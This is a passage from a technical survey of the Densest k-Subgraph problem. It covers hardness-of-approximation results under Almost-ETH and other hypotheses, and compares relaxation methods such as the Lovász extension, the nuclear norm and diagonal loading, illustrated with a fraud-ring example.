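The next step is to choose a number ℓ and build the graph. Each node is a partial assignment, which gives values to ℓ of the n variables. There are C(n, ℓ) ways to choose ℓ of the n variables and 2^ℓ ways to choose their values, so the graph has N = 2^ℓ · C(n, ℓ) nodes. Two nodes have an edge between them if they don't give the same variable different values and together they don't violate any clause whose variables they cover. The group size k is C(n, ℓ).

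With four variables and ℓ = 2, for example, the graph has 24 nodes and k is 6. Suppose one clause requires at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be true. The node "x₁ false, x₂ false" has no edge to "x₂ true, x₃ false", because they give x₂ different values. It has no edge to "x₃ false, x₄ true" either, because together they violate the clause. It has an edge to "x₃ true, x₄ true", unless together they violate another clause.

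If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, restricting it to each set of ℓ variables gives one node per set, or C(n, ℓ) nodes in total. These nodes never conflict or violate a clause, so they form a clique of exactly k nodes.

The difficult part is to show that an unsatisfiable formula produces no dense group. Manurangsi's main technical theorem states that if every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, then for any ℓ between n^(3/4)/δ and n/2, every group of C(n, ℓ) nodes has density at most

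2^(−δℓ⁴/n³).

Here δ > 0 is a constant that depends only on that fraction and on d.

The proof works by counting bicliques. A biclique consists of two lists of t nodes in which every node in the left list has an edge to every node in the right list. A lemma of Noga Alon shows that any group of k nodes with density α contains at least (α/2)^(t²) · k^(2t) bicliques. This is close to the number we would expect in a random graph, because there are k^(2t) ways to choose the lists and each of the t² pairs has an edge with probability α. So a group with few bicliques must have low density.

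To bound the number of bicliques, let A be the set of values that appear in the left list, such as "x₁ true", and let B be the same for the right list. Every left node has an edge to every right node, so no variable can have one value in A and the opposite value in B. Each variable therefore contributes at most two entries to A and B combined, either the same value in both sets or both values in one set. With n variables, the two sets have at most 2n entries together, and a simple count then gives at most k^(2t) bicliques for each choice of A and B.

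That limit is too high to be useful, but most of the combinations it includes are impossible. If many variables contribute fewer than two entries, A and B are smaller and there are fewer nodes to choose from. If many variables appear with both values on one side, a random choice of ℓ entries from that side will probably include both "x true" and "x false" for some variable x, which makes it an invalid node. This is a version of the birthday paradox, in which ℓ random choices from about n items produce around ℓ²/n matching pairs.

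The remaining possibility is that nearly every variable has the same single value on both sides. A and B then describe an almost complete assignment, which must violate many clauses. If a left node contained two variables from a violated clause, it would have no edge to some right node that contains the third. So no left node can contain such a pair, but a random choice of ℓ entries will again probably contain one.

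In all three cases, the number of bicliques falls by a factor of at least 2^(λℓ²/n) for each of the 2t nodes, where λ > 0 is a constant. There are at most 2^(4n) choices of A and B. If t = 4n²/(λℓ²), the total saving is 2^(8n), which leaves at most 2^(−4n) · k^(2t) bicliques. Comparing this with Alon's lemma gives (α/2)^(t²) ≤ 2^(−4n), and therefore

α ≤ 2 · 2^(−4n/t²) = 2 · 2^(−λ²ℓ⁴/(4n³)).

This is the theorem's bound with δ = λ²/8, as long as ℓ is large enough to absorb the factor of 2 in front.

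The argument works only if each variable has just two values. A variable with ten values could contribute up to ten entries to one side, so the limit of 2n would no longer hold. Braverman and colleagues had earlier used a similar graph with variables of more than two values and could rule out only a constant ratio.

A larger ℓ makes the groups sparser but the graph bigger, and building the graph must take less time than 3SAT requires under Almost-ETH. Manurangsi takes ℓ = ⌊n^(1−γ)⌋ with γ = ε/5. The graph then has at most 2^(2n^(1−γ) log n) nodes, and every group of k nodes has density at most 2^(−(δ/16)n^(1−4γ)). For large n, this is below 2^(−(log N)^(1−ε)), the density in the theorem. A polynomial-time algorithm that could detect the difference would solve 3SAT with m clauses in 2^(m^(1−γ/2)) time, contrary to Almost-ETH.

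This choice explains why the ratio shrank between the two versions. If ETH were true, ℓ could be within a polylogarithmic factor of n, but now it must be smaller than n by a factor of a fixed power of n.

The reduction also works only if ℓ is at least about n^(3/4), so even ruling out a constant ratio requires building a graph in around 2^(m^(3/4)) steps. If someone found a 3SAT algorithm that fast, the theorem would no longer imply anything about DkS.

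### Other assumptions that lead to hardness

Several other proofs start from different assumptions. The simplest uses the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis (SSEH) of Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer, which concerns graphs in which every node has D edges, and sets of k nodes, where k is a small fraction of the total. According to SSEH, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where some such set keeps almost all its edges inside from graphs where every such set has almost all its edges leaving it.

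The members of a set have kD edge-ends in total, and each edge inside the set uses two. The set has 0.99kD/2 edges inside if 1% of these ends belong to edges that leave it, and 0.01kD/2 if 99% do. An algorithm for DkS with a ratio below 99 could tell these cases apart. SSEH allows any percentage in place of 1% if the sets are small enough, so it rules out every constant ratio.

Manurangsi reviews the other main proofs. Uriel Feige assumed that no fast algorithm can reliably certify that random 3SAT formulas are unsatisfiable. Noga Alon and colleagues assumed that finding a large clique hidden in a random graph is hard. Subhash Khot assumed only that some problems in NP take at least 2^(n^ε) time for some ε > 0, even with randomized algorithms. Mark Braverman and colleagues originally assumed ETH, but their proof still gives nearly the same result under Almost-ETH.

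| Proof | Assumption | Ratio that fast algorithms can't achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Feige, 2002 | Random 3SAT is hard to refute | some constant above 1 |
| Khot, 2006 | Some NP problems take 2^(n^ε) time | 1 + δ, for some small δ |
| Raghavendra and Steurer, 2010 | SSEH | any constant |
| Alon and colleagues, 2011 | Planted clique hypothesis | any constant |
| Alon and colleagues, 2011 | Finding a planted clique takes more than n^(O(√log n)) time | 2^(O((log n)^(2/3))) |
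| Braverman and colleagues, 2017 | Almost-ETH (originally ETH) | 1 + ε, for some small ε |
| Manurangsi, 2026 | Almost-ETH | 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any ε |

Khot's result is probably the safest, although it rules out the least. Refuting its assumption would take algorithms that solve every problem in NP in 2^(n^ε) time for every ε > 0. Computational Complexity notes that this would require solving 3SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) time, which OpenAI's algorithm doesn't come close to. So polynomial-time algorithms very likely can't achieve approximation ratios arbitrarily close to 1 for DkS.

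Braverman and colleagues rule out only a small constant ratio, 1 + ε, but their result holds even for graphs that contain a k-clique and for algorithms that take longer than polynomial time. It assumes Almost-ETH and covers running times up to n^((log n)^(1−δ)), for any constant δ > 0. Feige and Seltser's algorithm achieves this ratio on such graphs in n^(O(log n)) time for a fixed ε, so its running time is close to the best possible. Braverman and colleagues' reduction takes only about 2^(√m) steps, so their proof would still hold if 3SAT had a much faster algorithm than Manurangsi's proof allows.

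The case for constant-factor hardness doesn't depend on any single hypothesis. Laekhanukit and colleagues point out that SSEH isn't known to imply the planted clique, random 3SAT or exponential-time assumptions, or to follow from them. The hardness of DkS therefore still had other support when ETH was refuted. But each of these assumptions rests mainly on researchers' failure to find fast algorithms, and AI models have recently found algorithms that researchers had missed.

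The hardness of DkS also extends to related versions of the problem. Manurangsi's new theorem rules out the same kind of ratio when the group may have at most k members. For groups of at least k members, Laekhanukit and colleagues show that if no fast algorithm approximates DkS within any constant, then none achieves a ratio below 3/2. They originally derived the 3/2 bound from ETH, among other assumptions, but with Manurangsi's revision it follows from Almost-ETH.

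None of the results in the table comes near the ratio of about n^(1/4) that the best algorithm achieves. *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm, 2020) mentions one proof that rules out a fixed power of n, but it relies on a strong conjecture that semidefinite programs, a type of convex relaxation, are the best algorithms for a wide class of random problems. Hardness of this kind for DkS would imply similar hardness for Label Cover, the starting point for most proofs that approximation is NP-hard. Researchers haven't been able to prove that even assuming ETH, so Manurangsi considers it out of reach with current knowledge.

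### Why the Unique Games proof doesn't settle the question

In September 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof reached researchers on 11 September, before its release. The result doesn't settle how hard DkS is to approximate, although many proofs that approximation is hard had assumed the conjecture.

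A unique game has variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, and constraints on pairs of variables. For each value of one variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. An example of such a constraint is x − y = 3 modulo 7. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. The conjecture concerns games in which an assignment might satisfy almost every constraint.

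*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the theorem's exact form. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, there is a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games with a fixed number of values. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the resulting game's constraints, and if it is unsatisfiable, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the accompanying Lean proof covers the full statement. OpenAI also published separate, direct proofs of several consequences, including that it is NP-hard to approximate Vertex Cover within any fixed factor below 2.

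In a revision that appeared about a month after the date on OpenAI's proof, Manurangsi states that no hardness of approximation for DkS is known under the Unique Games Conjecture. Raghavendra and Steurer needed a stronger version of the conjecture, in which the constraint graph must have no small, nearly isolated set of variables.

An example shows why this condition matters. Take a game with 10,000 variables and 100 possible values for each, and make a graph with one node for each variable-value pair, or a million nodes in all. An edge joins two nodes if their values satisfy a constraint. An assignment selects one node for each variable, giving a set of 10,000 nodes. If the assignment satisfies almost every constraint, few edges leave this set, so it is relatively dense. Searching for a dense group of 10,000 nodes might therefore seem to reveal whether the game has a good assignment.

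But suppose that 100 of the variables share almost no constraints with the others. Those variables, with all their values, also make up 10,000 nodes, and few edges leave that set either. The set exists whether or not the game has a good assignment, so finding it doesn't help us tell which is the case. The extra condition is needed to rule out such sets, and OpenAI's theorem doesn't guarantee that its games satisfy it.

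SSEH still appears to be open. Papers from November 2026 continue to assume it, including *Two (2 + ε)-Approximation Algorithms for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Flows in High Degree Places* (Hershkowitz and Huang, 2026), the second of which calls it a standard assumption. A proof of SSEH would show that approximating DkS within any constant is NP-hard, a much firmer result than any now available.

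*Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* disproves a hypothesis about expanding graphs from earlier in 2026. The hypothesis was that it is hard to decide whether half the nodes can touch almost every edge in certain regular graphs whose small sets of nodes all have many neighbours. The paper gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that decides this for the settings used in the earlier work. This doesn't affect SSEH, which is a different hypothesis.

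### Small groups in large graphs

Manurangsi's hard graphs don't look much like a small ring on a large platform. The graph has 2^ℓ times as many nodes as the clique, but the clique is so large that N is only k^(1+o(1)). In the running example, the ring has 20 members among 10,000 accounts, so the platform has about k³ nodes. If k is small, we can ask whether there is an algorithm that is fast in n, even if it is very slow in k. Such an algorithm takes f(k) · poly(n) time, where f can grow arbitrarily fast.

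ETH used to answer this question too, because it implied that no algorithm finds a clique of k nodes in f(k) · n^(o(k)) time. Since DkS includes the clique problem, the same limit applied to exact algorithms for DkS. Almost-ETH is too coarse to replace ETH in such arguments, because it doesn't separate exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. As Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Stefan Szeider has proposed a new assumption that restores the limit. The assumption is that no algorithm finds a clique with one node from each row of a k × k grid in 2^(o(k log k)) time. The new 3SAT algorithms aren't known to contradict it.

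Chalermsook and colleagues showed that, under Gap-ETH, no f(k) · poly(n) algorithm approximates the problem within a ratio of k^(o(1)). Gap-ETH can no longer be assumed either, but Manurangsi and colleagues had already proved a stronger result from their "strongish" version of the planted clique hypothesis. The standard hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a hidden clique much smaller than √n in a random graph, and *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that decades of work haven't produced one. The strongish version makes the stronger claim that detection takes n^(Ω(log n)) time for some clique size n^δ with δ below ½.

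This would make the best known methods optimal up to a constant in the exponent. One such method guesses about log n members of the clique and checks whether their common neighbours form a clique, which takes n^(O(log n)) time.

Under the strongish hypothesis, no f(k) · poly(n) algorithm for DkS achieves a ratio that grows more slowly than k (written o(k)), even if the graph contains a clique of k nodes. Returning any connected group of k nodes, such as a star, gives a ratio of at most k/2, which nearly matches this limit.

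The proof builds a new graph from a random graph G that may contain a planted clique. Each node of the new graph is a random set of ℓ nodes from G, and an edge joins two sets if their members together form a clique in G. If G has a planted clique, the sets that fall entirely inside it form a clique in the new graph.

If G has no planted clique, a dense group in the new graph is extremely unlikely. The random sets hardly overlap, so an edge between two of them requires about ℓ² links in G from one set to the other. A group of k sets with γk² edges therefore requires on the order of γk²ℓ² links. Each link exists with probability ½, so all of them exist with probability 2^(−Ω(γk²ℓ²)). For a suitable ℓ, this probability is still small when multiplied by the number of possible groups.

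Counting bicliques, as in the 3SAT proof, couldn't have given such a strong limit. That method shows that the graph has no biclique with t nodes on each side, which gives a gap of only about k^(1/t). And t can't be a constant, because an algorithm could then search for those bicliques directly in n^(O(t)) time and tell the two cases apart.

Manurangsi and colleagues also show that even a constant-factor approximation takes n^(Ω(k)) time under their hypothesis. Checking every group takes about n^k time, so better algorithms could reduce only the constant factor in the exponent. The faster clique algorithms of November 2026 are consistent with this, since their exponents still grow in proportion to k.

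The strongish hypothesis is bold because it rules out every algorithm that takes n^(o(log n)) time, not just polynomial-time ones. The main evidence is that it holds for some broad classes of algorithm, including a large family of semidefinite relaxations. It was still in use after the fall of ETH. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (Kapralov, Łącki and colleagues, 2026) relies on it for a limit on how small a group a fast algorithm can guarantee to return.

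They study graphs with two kinds of node, such as accounts and products, in which edges join only nodes of different kinds. Suppose that up to k accounts and up to k products form a dense block. Starting from almost any member, their algorithm finds a block whose density is within a constant factor of the original's, after reading only about k⁴ entries from the lists of neighbours. (Density here is the number of edges divided by the geometric mean of the two sides' sizes.)

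However, the new block can have about k² nodes, or around 400 if k is 20. Under the strongish hypothesis, no f(k) · poly(n) algorithm can guarantee a constant factor with substantially fewer nodes. Kapralov and colleagues note that the output may contain no members of the original block. A single popular product with enough buyers can be dense enough to qualify as the output.

The limit for DkS itself excludes ratios that grow more slowly than k, but not a ratio of k/10, which would be 2 for a ring of 20. That guarantee would be useful to an investigator, and no known result rules it out for groups of that size.

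## How do convex relaxations such as the Lovász extension work, and when do they fail?

The algorithms with the best worst-case guarantees are too slow for large graphs, so researchers looking for dense groups in real data often use relaxations instead. A relaxation gives each account a membership between 0 and 1, and the memberships must add up to k. An algorithm can then improve the memberships in small steps, which is impossible when every account is either in or out. Rounding then turns the result into a group of k accounts.

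Maximizing xᵀWx can still be hard when x is allowed fractional entries, because the problem can have many false peaks, where no small change helps but a much better solution exists elsewhere. A convex relaxation has no false peaks, so fast algorithms can solve it. Konar and Sidiropoulos built one for DkS from the Lovász extension.

### Submodularity and the Lovász extension

Let F be a function that gives a number to every set of nodes. F is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a new node v adds at least as much to a small set A as to any larger set B that contains A:

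F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

The number of edges inside a group behaves the opposite way. Suppose account b has links to accounts a and c, which have no link to each other. Adding c to the set {a} adds no edges, while adding c to {a, b} adds one. Adding members to a group never reduces the number of contacts a newcomer has in it, so e(S) is "supermodular" and −e(S) is submodular. DkS is therefore the problem of minimising the submodular function −e(S) over groups of exactly k nodes.

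The Lovász extension assigns a value to fractional memberships too. *Density Functions subject to a Co-Matroid Constraint* (2012) defines it by sorting the nodes so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. If Sᵢ is the set of the first i nodes, and the empty set has value zero, the extension is

f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)F(S₁) + (x₂ − x₃)F(S₂) + … + xₙF(Sₙ).

In the three-account example, suppose that a has membership 1, b has 0.7 and c has 0.3. The sets are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, which have 0, 1 and 2 edges. The extension of the edge count is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.

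The extension also equals the average of F over the sets that a random threshold keeps, as in the argument about Charikar's linear program. The threshold keeps both endpoints of an edge with probability min(xᵢ, xⱼ), so the extension of the edge count is the sum of wᵢⱼ · min(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all edges, which is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 in the example.

The Lovász extension is convex exactly when F is submodular. Because −e(S) is submodular, its extension is convex, and minimising it means maximising the sum of the minima. Konar and Sidiropoulos chose this extension because it is also the tightest possible, meaning that no convex function that stays at or below −e(S) on every definite set exceeds the extension anywhere in between.

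### The relaxation and its solver

Konar and Sidiropoulos reach the same formula from another direction, which helps to explain what the relaxation rewards. The volume of a group is the total number of links its members have, and its cut is the number of links that leave the group. The volume counts each internal edge twice and each outgoing edge once, so

e(S) = ½ (volume − cut).

With fractional memberships, the volume becomes the sum of dᵢxᵢ, where dᵢ is the degree of node i, and the cut becomes the sum of wᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|. Half the difference is again the sum of wᵢⱼ · min(xᵢ, xⱼ). The relaxed problem is therefore

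maximise the sum of wᵢⱼ · min(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 and x₁ + … + xₙ = k.

High scores go to memberships that are concentrated on well-connected accounts but differ little between neighbours.

The absolute values make the objective jagged, and simple gradient methods converge slowly on it. Konar and Sidiropoulos use a version of the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a problem into easier parts and makes their solutions agree. They give each edge its own variable for the difference between its two ends, and then repeat three steps:

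1. Adjust the memberships to match the edge variables more closely, with a bonus for high-degree nodes. Then subtract the same amount from every membership and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. A bisection search finds the amount that makes the total equal k.
2. Move each edge variable towards zero, and set it to zero if it is already small.
3. Record the remaining mismatch on each edge, so that the next round corrects for it.

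After t rounds the error is of order 1/t, compared with 1/√t for the simple gradient method. Apart from the bisection, each round handles every node and edge separately, so it takes little computation.

The solution usually contains fractions, so it needs rounding. The simplest method keeps the k accounts with the highest memberships. Konar and Sidiropoulos also use the memberships as a starting point for the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which they use to look for a higher value of the original sum xᵀWx. At each step, the algorithm adds up the memberships of each account's neighbours, finds the k accounts with the highest totals, and moves the memberships part of the way towards that group. The search can stop at a local maximum that isn't the best overall, but in their experiments it always ended with every membership at 0 or 1.

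They tested the method on eight real graphs, from a network of 1,224 political blogs to a Wikipedia communication network with 2.4 million nodes. They compared it with a greedy algorithm that takes the k/2 accounts with the most links and adds the k/2 others with the most links to those. Another comparison was the truncated power method, which repeatedly multiplies the memberships by the table of edges and keeps the k largest values. A third method replaced the table of edges with a much simpler approximation and solved DkS on that.

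The Lovász relaxation followed by Frank–Wolfe consistently performed best. For groups of up to 100 nodes, it often reached an upper limit on density that the researchers computed for each graph, which proves those answers optimal. Otherwise it typically reached 65–80% of the limit. The largest graphs took 15 minutes on average on an ordinary workstation.

These results are much better than the worst-case theory would suggest, but the relaxation only partly explains them, because Frank–Wolfe improved on the groups found by simply keeping the highest memberships. There is also no proven guarantee of how good the final group will be. The experiments measured only density, on graphs with no labelled rings, so they don't show how often the method would find a ring.

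### Why the relaxation can miss a ring

The relaxation limits the total membership to k, but not how many accounts can share it. In the three-account example with k = 2, the best real pair has one edge and scores 1, while giving each of the three accounts a membership of 2/3 scores 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3.

The relaxed score is at most kλ, where λ is the highest number of edges per node in any group. Dividing every membership by k makes the memberships sum to 1 and divides the score by k. The result is the objective of Charikar's linear program for the free-size problem, which can't exceed λ.

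Suppose the group with λ edges per node has s members, where s is at least k. Giving each of them a membership of k/s produces a total membership of k and a score of λs · k/s = kλ, which meets the limit. The relaxation therefore returns the densest subgraph of any size, scaled down, whenever that subgraph has at least k members.

In the running example, the densest subgraph of any size is almost certainly the whole platform, with about 50 edges per node. The best fractional solution gives each of the 10,000 accounts a membership of 0.002 and scores about 20 × 50 = 1,000. The table compares this solution with two definite groups.

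| Memberships | Volume | Cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each ring member, 0 for everyone else | about 2,190 | about 2,000 | 95 |
| The same, if the ring were a clique | about 2,380 | about 2,000 | 190 |
| 0.002 for every account | about 2,000 | 0 | about 1,000 |

The ring has a slightly larger volume than the uniform solution, but it loses nearly all of that volume because its members have about 2,000 links to outsiders. The uniform solution has no cut because every account has the same membership as its neighbours.

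Rounding can't fix this, because equal memberships contain no information about who belongs to the ring. Keeping the top 20 means choosing 20 accounts arbitrarily, with about 2 edges among them. If Frank–Wolfe starts from the uniform solution, it first moves towards the 20 accounts with the most edges. Few of these are likely to be ring members, who have only slightly more edges than average.

The random threshold helps to explain why the tightest convex function can still be so inaccurate. Under the uniform solution, the threshold keeps all 10,000 accounts with probability 0.002 and none otherwise. The average group size is 20, as required, but no group of 20 appears. This happens because the function is the tightest one when groups can be any size, and the relaxation imposes the size limit only on average.

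The relaxed score is always the highest average number of edges we can get by choosing a group at random, provided the average group size is k. The score is therefore exact only if, for some penalty τ per member, the densest group of k has the highest value of e(S) − τ|S| among groups of every size. The maximum-flow method for the free-size problem can find such groups by trying different penalties, so when the relaxation is exact, it finds nothing that the flow method would miss. Otherwise, it provides fractional memberships to round.

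### When the relaxation does help

The relaxation can be exact on a ring only if the ring has at least as many edges per node as the whole platform. On the example platform, even a clique would need at least 101 members to meet this condition, but many real graphs are much sparser. The table shows six benchmark graphs from *On Densest k-Subgraph Mining and Diagonal Loading* (Lu, Sidiropoulos and Konar, 2024), with edges per node calculated from the paper's node counts, edge counts and clique sizes.

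| Graph | Nodes | Edges per node, whole graph | Members of largest clique | Edges per node, largest clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 21.8 | 69 | 34 |
| Stanford web pages | 281,903 | 7.1 | 61 | 30 |
| YouTube | 1,134,890 | 2.6 | 17 | 8 |
| Pokec | 1,632,803 | 13.7 | 29 | 14 |
| Skitter (internet routes) | 1,696,415 | 6.5 | 67 | 33 |
| Orkut | 3,072,441 | 38.1 | 51 | 25 |

In five of the six graphs, the largest clique has more edges per node than the whole graph, so the uniform solution doesn't beat it, though some other large group still might. In Orkut, the uniform solution does beat the largest clique. With k = 51 it scores about 1,945, which is more than the 1,275 pairs that 51 accounts can form.

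An analyst can also make the graph sparser before searching it. Suppose a shorter time window cut the chance of a link between ordinary accounts from 0.01 to 0.0005 but kept the links within the ring. The platform would then have 2.5 edges per node and the ring would still have 4.75, so the relaxation would probably find the ring exactly. But it is hard to choose a window that removes coincidental links and keeps the ring's.

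Another remedy is to look for the k nodes that contain the most triangles rather than the most edges, as Konar and Sidiropoulos (2022) do in *The Triangle-Densest-k-Subgraph Problem*. The number of triangles is also supermodular, and its Lovász extension takes the smallest of the three nodes' memberships in each triangle and sums these over all triangles. They solve this relaxation with mirror descent, a gradient method that multiplies memberships by a factor at each step instead of adding to them.

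They tested it on six graphs with up to 1.8 million nodes. For groups of up to 200, it found more edges than the methods designed to count edges, often by a wide margin. The edge version was usually slightly better once the density fell below about 0.5, possibly because a graph can have about half of all possible edges without any triangles. This happens, for example, when the accounts form two equal camps and link only to the opposite camp.

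Triangles help because they are much rarer by chance than edges. The example platform has about 167,000 triangles, or 17 per node. A ring of 20 that formed a clique would have 1,140, or 57 per node, so the triangle relaxation would favour it over the uniform solution. The actual ring, with half its links missing, has only about 143 triangles, or 7 per node. A 20-member ring would need a density above about 0.66 to have more triangles per node than the platform.

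The same construction works for cliques of four accounts if the score uses the smallest of the four memberships. About 416 such cliques form by chance among the platform's ordinary accounts, or 0.04 per account. The ring contains about 76, or nearly 4 per account. A relaxation that counted cliques of four would therefore probably point to the ring, at least on this random platform.

Konar and Sidiropoulos's proof that the triangle problem is hard to approximate relies on Manurangsi's 2017 theorem, which assumes ETH. The proof converts hardness for DkS into hardness for the triangle problem, so Manurangsi's revised theorem, which needs only Almost-ETH, can probably replace the 2017 one.

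### The nuclear-norm relaxation

*Guaranteed Recovery of Planted Cliques and Dense Subgraphs by Convex Relaxation* (Ames, 2018) represents a group as a table X with a row and a column for every account. An entry is 1 if both accounts are in the group and 0 otherwise. The table has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. A second table, Y, corrects the entries of X for pairs that have no edge, so the densest group is the one whose Y has the fewest non-zero entries.

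Ames obtains a convex problem by replacing both requirements. The nuclear norm, which is the sum of a table's singular values, stands in for the rank, and the sum of absolute values stands in for the number of non-zero entries. The problem is to

minimise ‖X‖* + γ‖Y‖₁,

subject to three conditions: the entries of X lie between 0 and 1, they add up to k², and Y cancels X on every pair without an edge. The number γ sets the penalty for missing edges.

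Unlike the Lovász relaxation, this one comes with a proof that it finds certain hidden groups. As before, p is the probability of an edge inside the group and q the probability elsewhere. If p > q and some milder conditions hold, Ames shows that the solution is very likely to be exactly the hidden group whenever

(p − q)(1 − q)k > c · max{√q, 1/√((1 − q)k)} · √n · log n,

where c is a constant. If p and q are fixed, k has to be at least of order √n · log n. If q and the fraction of missing links inside the group are both at most of order 1/k, then n^(1/3) · log n is enough.

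A second theorem covers an adversary who places edges deliberately. The relaxation still finds the group if the number of missing edges inside it and the number of extra edges elsewhere are both below a small constant times k². Each member must also be linked to more than half of the group. No method could improve on this tolerance by more than a constant factor, because about k²/2 extra edges are enough to build a rival clique.

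The example is far outside the range of both theorems. The platform has 500,000 background edges, while k² is 400. One of the milder conditions in the random case requires (p − q)k to be at least 72 log k, which excludes every ring with fewer than 400 members.

A direct calculation shows that the method fails here, which doesn't follow from the theorem not applying. The table gives the objective for three choices of X. The last one spreads the total evenly over the pairs that have edges, and its nuclear norm comes from the standard formula for the singular values of a random graph.

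| Choice of X | Nuclear norm | Sum of corrections | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden ring | 20 | 190 | 20 + 190γ |
| The same value for every pair | 0.04 | 396 | 0.04 + 396γ |
| The same value for every linked pair | about 34 | 0 | about 34 |

The ring beats the second choice only if γ is above 0.097, and it beats the third only if γ is below about 0.073. No value of γ satisfies both conditions, so the ring is never the solution. If the ring were a clique, its objective would be 20 for every γ, and it would beat both alternatives as long as γ was above about 0.05.

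Choosing γ is also a problem in practice, because the right value depends on p and q, which an investigator doesn't know. Ames shows that γ = 6/k works if the chance of an edge outside the group and the chance of a missing edge inside it add up to at most ½.

The method also requires very large tables, with 100 million entries for a platform with 10,000 accounts. Lu and colleagues consider it impractical even for graphs of moderate size. They make a similar criticism of a later semidefinite relaxation by Polina Bombina and Ames, which also has a recovery guarantee for a particular random model.

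### Diagonal loading

Lu and colleagues give up convexity in order to remove the advantage of fractional solutions. They maximise

xᵀ(A + λI)x

over the same memberships, where A is the table of edges and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (λ is now a number that the analyst chooses, not the number of edges per node.) The extra term is λ times the sum of the squared memberships. For a definite group this is always λk, so it doesn't affect which group is best. For fractional memberships it is smaller, so they pay a penalty.

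The uniform solution now scores only about 4 on the example platform, because each edge contributes the product of its endpoints' memberships instead of their minimum. With λ = 1, the ring scores 190 + 20 = 210.

Lu and colleagues prove that if λ is at least 1, some group with no fractional memberships always achieves the highest score. Given any two accounts with fractional memberships, we can move membership from the one with the smaller gradient to the one with the larger gradient until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Moving an amount δ changes the score by at least 2(λ − 1)δ² if the two accounts are linked and 2λδ² if they aren't. Neither is negative, so we can repeat the step without lowering the score until no fractions remain.

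No λ below 1 works for every graph. Suppose three accounts are all linked to each other and k = 2. If λ = 0, fully including two accounts and leaving out the third scores 2, but giving each account a membership of 2/3 scores 8/3. If λ = 1, both score 4. An earlier proof by Siddharth Barman needed λ = 2.

This doesn't make DkS easy, because the new problem has local maxima that aren't global, and finding the global maximum is as hard as solving DkS. With λ = 1, the search can stop at any group where no outsider has more than one extra link to the group compared with its least connected member. Raising λ makes this condition easier to meet, and Lu and colleagues prove that above 1, a larger λ can create new local maxima but never remove existing ones. On the Facebook graph, they found less dense groups with λ = 10 or 100 than with λ = 1, and slower convergence with λ = 0 or 0.1.

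They use Frank–Wolfe as the main solver and start from equal memberships. Each step takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. On the six graphs in the earlier table, Frank–Wolfe found the densest groups in the vast majority of comparisons and was faster than methods of similar quality. It always reached a definite group within 1,000 steps.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the Lovász relaxation, because Lu and colleagues rounded its solution by keeping the vertices with the highest membership values and left out the Frank–Wolfe refinement that had given the best results in 2021. Still, Frank–Wolfe's success from a uniform start suggests that the local search can do well without the convex relaxation.

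A newer benchmark ranks the methods differently. In *A Scalable and Exact Relaxation for Densest k-Subgraph via Error Bounds*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on six other graphs, including a road network and a LiveJournal network with 4.8 million nodes. The Lovász relaxation did well on all six, while Frank–Wolfe was less consistent. Their own method, EP-Prox, took about half as long as the Lovász relaxation to find groups of similar density.

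The different graphs and starting points may explain the disagreement. Each team also reported good results for its own new method, and Aritra Konar co-wrote all of these solver papers, so an independent comparison would be useful. The evidence suggests that several methods find dense groups in large real graphs, and that the simple greedy algorithm is often much worse.

EP-Prox drops the requirement that memberships sum to k and adds a penalty that is zero only when k memberships are 1 and the rest are 0. At each step it follows the gradient, raises the k highest memberships, lowers the rest by the same amount, and limits all of them to between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, the relaxed and original problems have the same local and global optima.

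The theorem guarantees only that the method's local optima are definite groups, and such a group could have no edges at all. Every group of k counts as a local optimum of the original problem because no other definite group is arbitrarily close to it. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk of poor results in practice by starting with a tiny penalty and increasing it gradually.

### Limits of stronger convex relaxations

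Adding constraints to a convex relaxation can make it more accurate. The standard measure of accuracy is the integrality gap, the largest factor by which the relaxed score can exceed the best score of an actual k-member group. *Polynomial integrality gaps for strong SDP relaxations of Densest k-subgraph* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2011) reports a gap of at least order n/k for the natural linear program for DkS. That program is Charikar's with memberships that sum to k instead of 1, so it is another form of the Lovász relaxation.

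Adding the constraint that no member can have more than k − 1 links inside the group lowers the relaxed score on the example platform from 1,000 to about 190, the number of edges in a k-member clique. But the uniform memberships can reach that score if each edge counts for less, so the solution still doesn't identify the ring.

The Sherali–Adams hierarchy adds such constraints systematically. Level r has a variable for every set of up to r accounts. Each variable represents the probability that all the accounts in its set belong to the group, and the constraints require these probabilities to be consistent. Level n is exact, but solving level r takes n^(O(r)) time.

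Bhaskara and colleagues show that even about log n/log log n levels leave a gap of nearly n^(1/4). They use a random graph with average degree √n · log n and set k = √n. No group of k members in such a graph has an average degree above order log² n, but the relaxation has a solution with an average degree of nearly n^(1/4).

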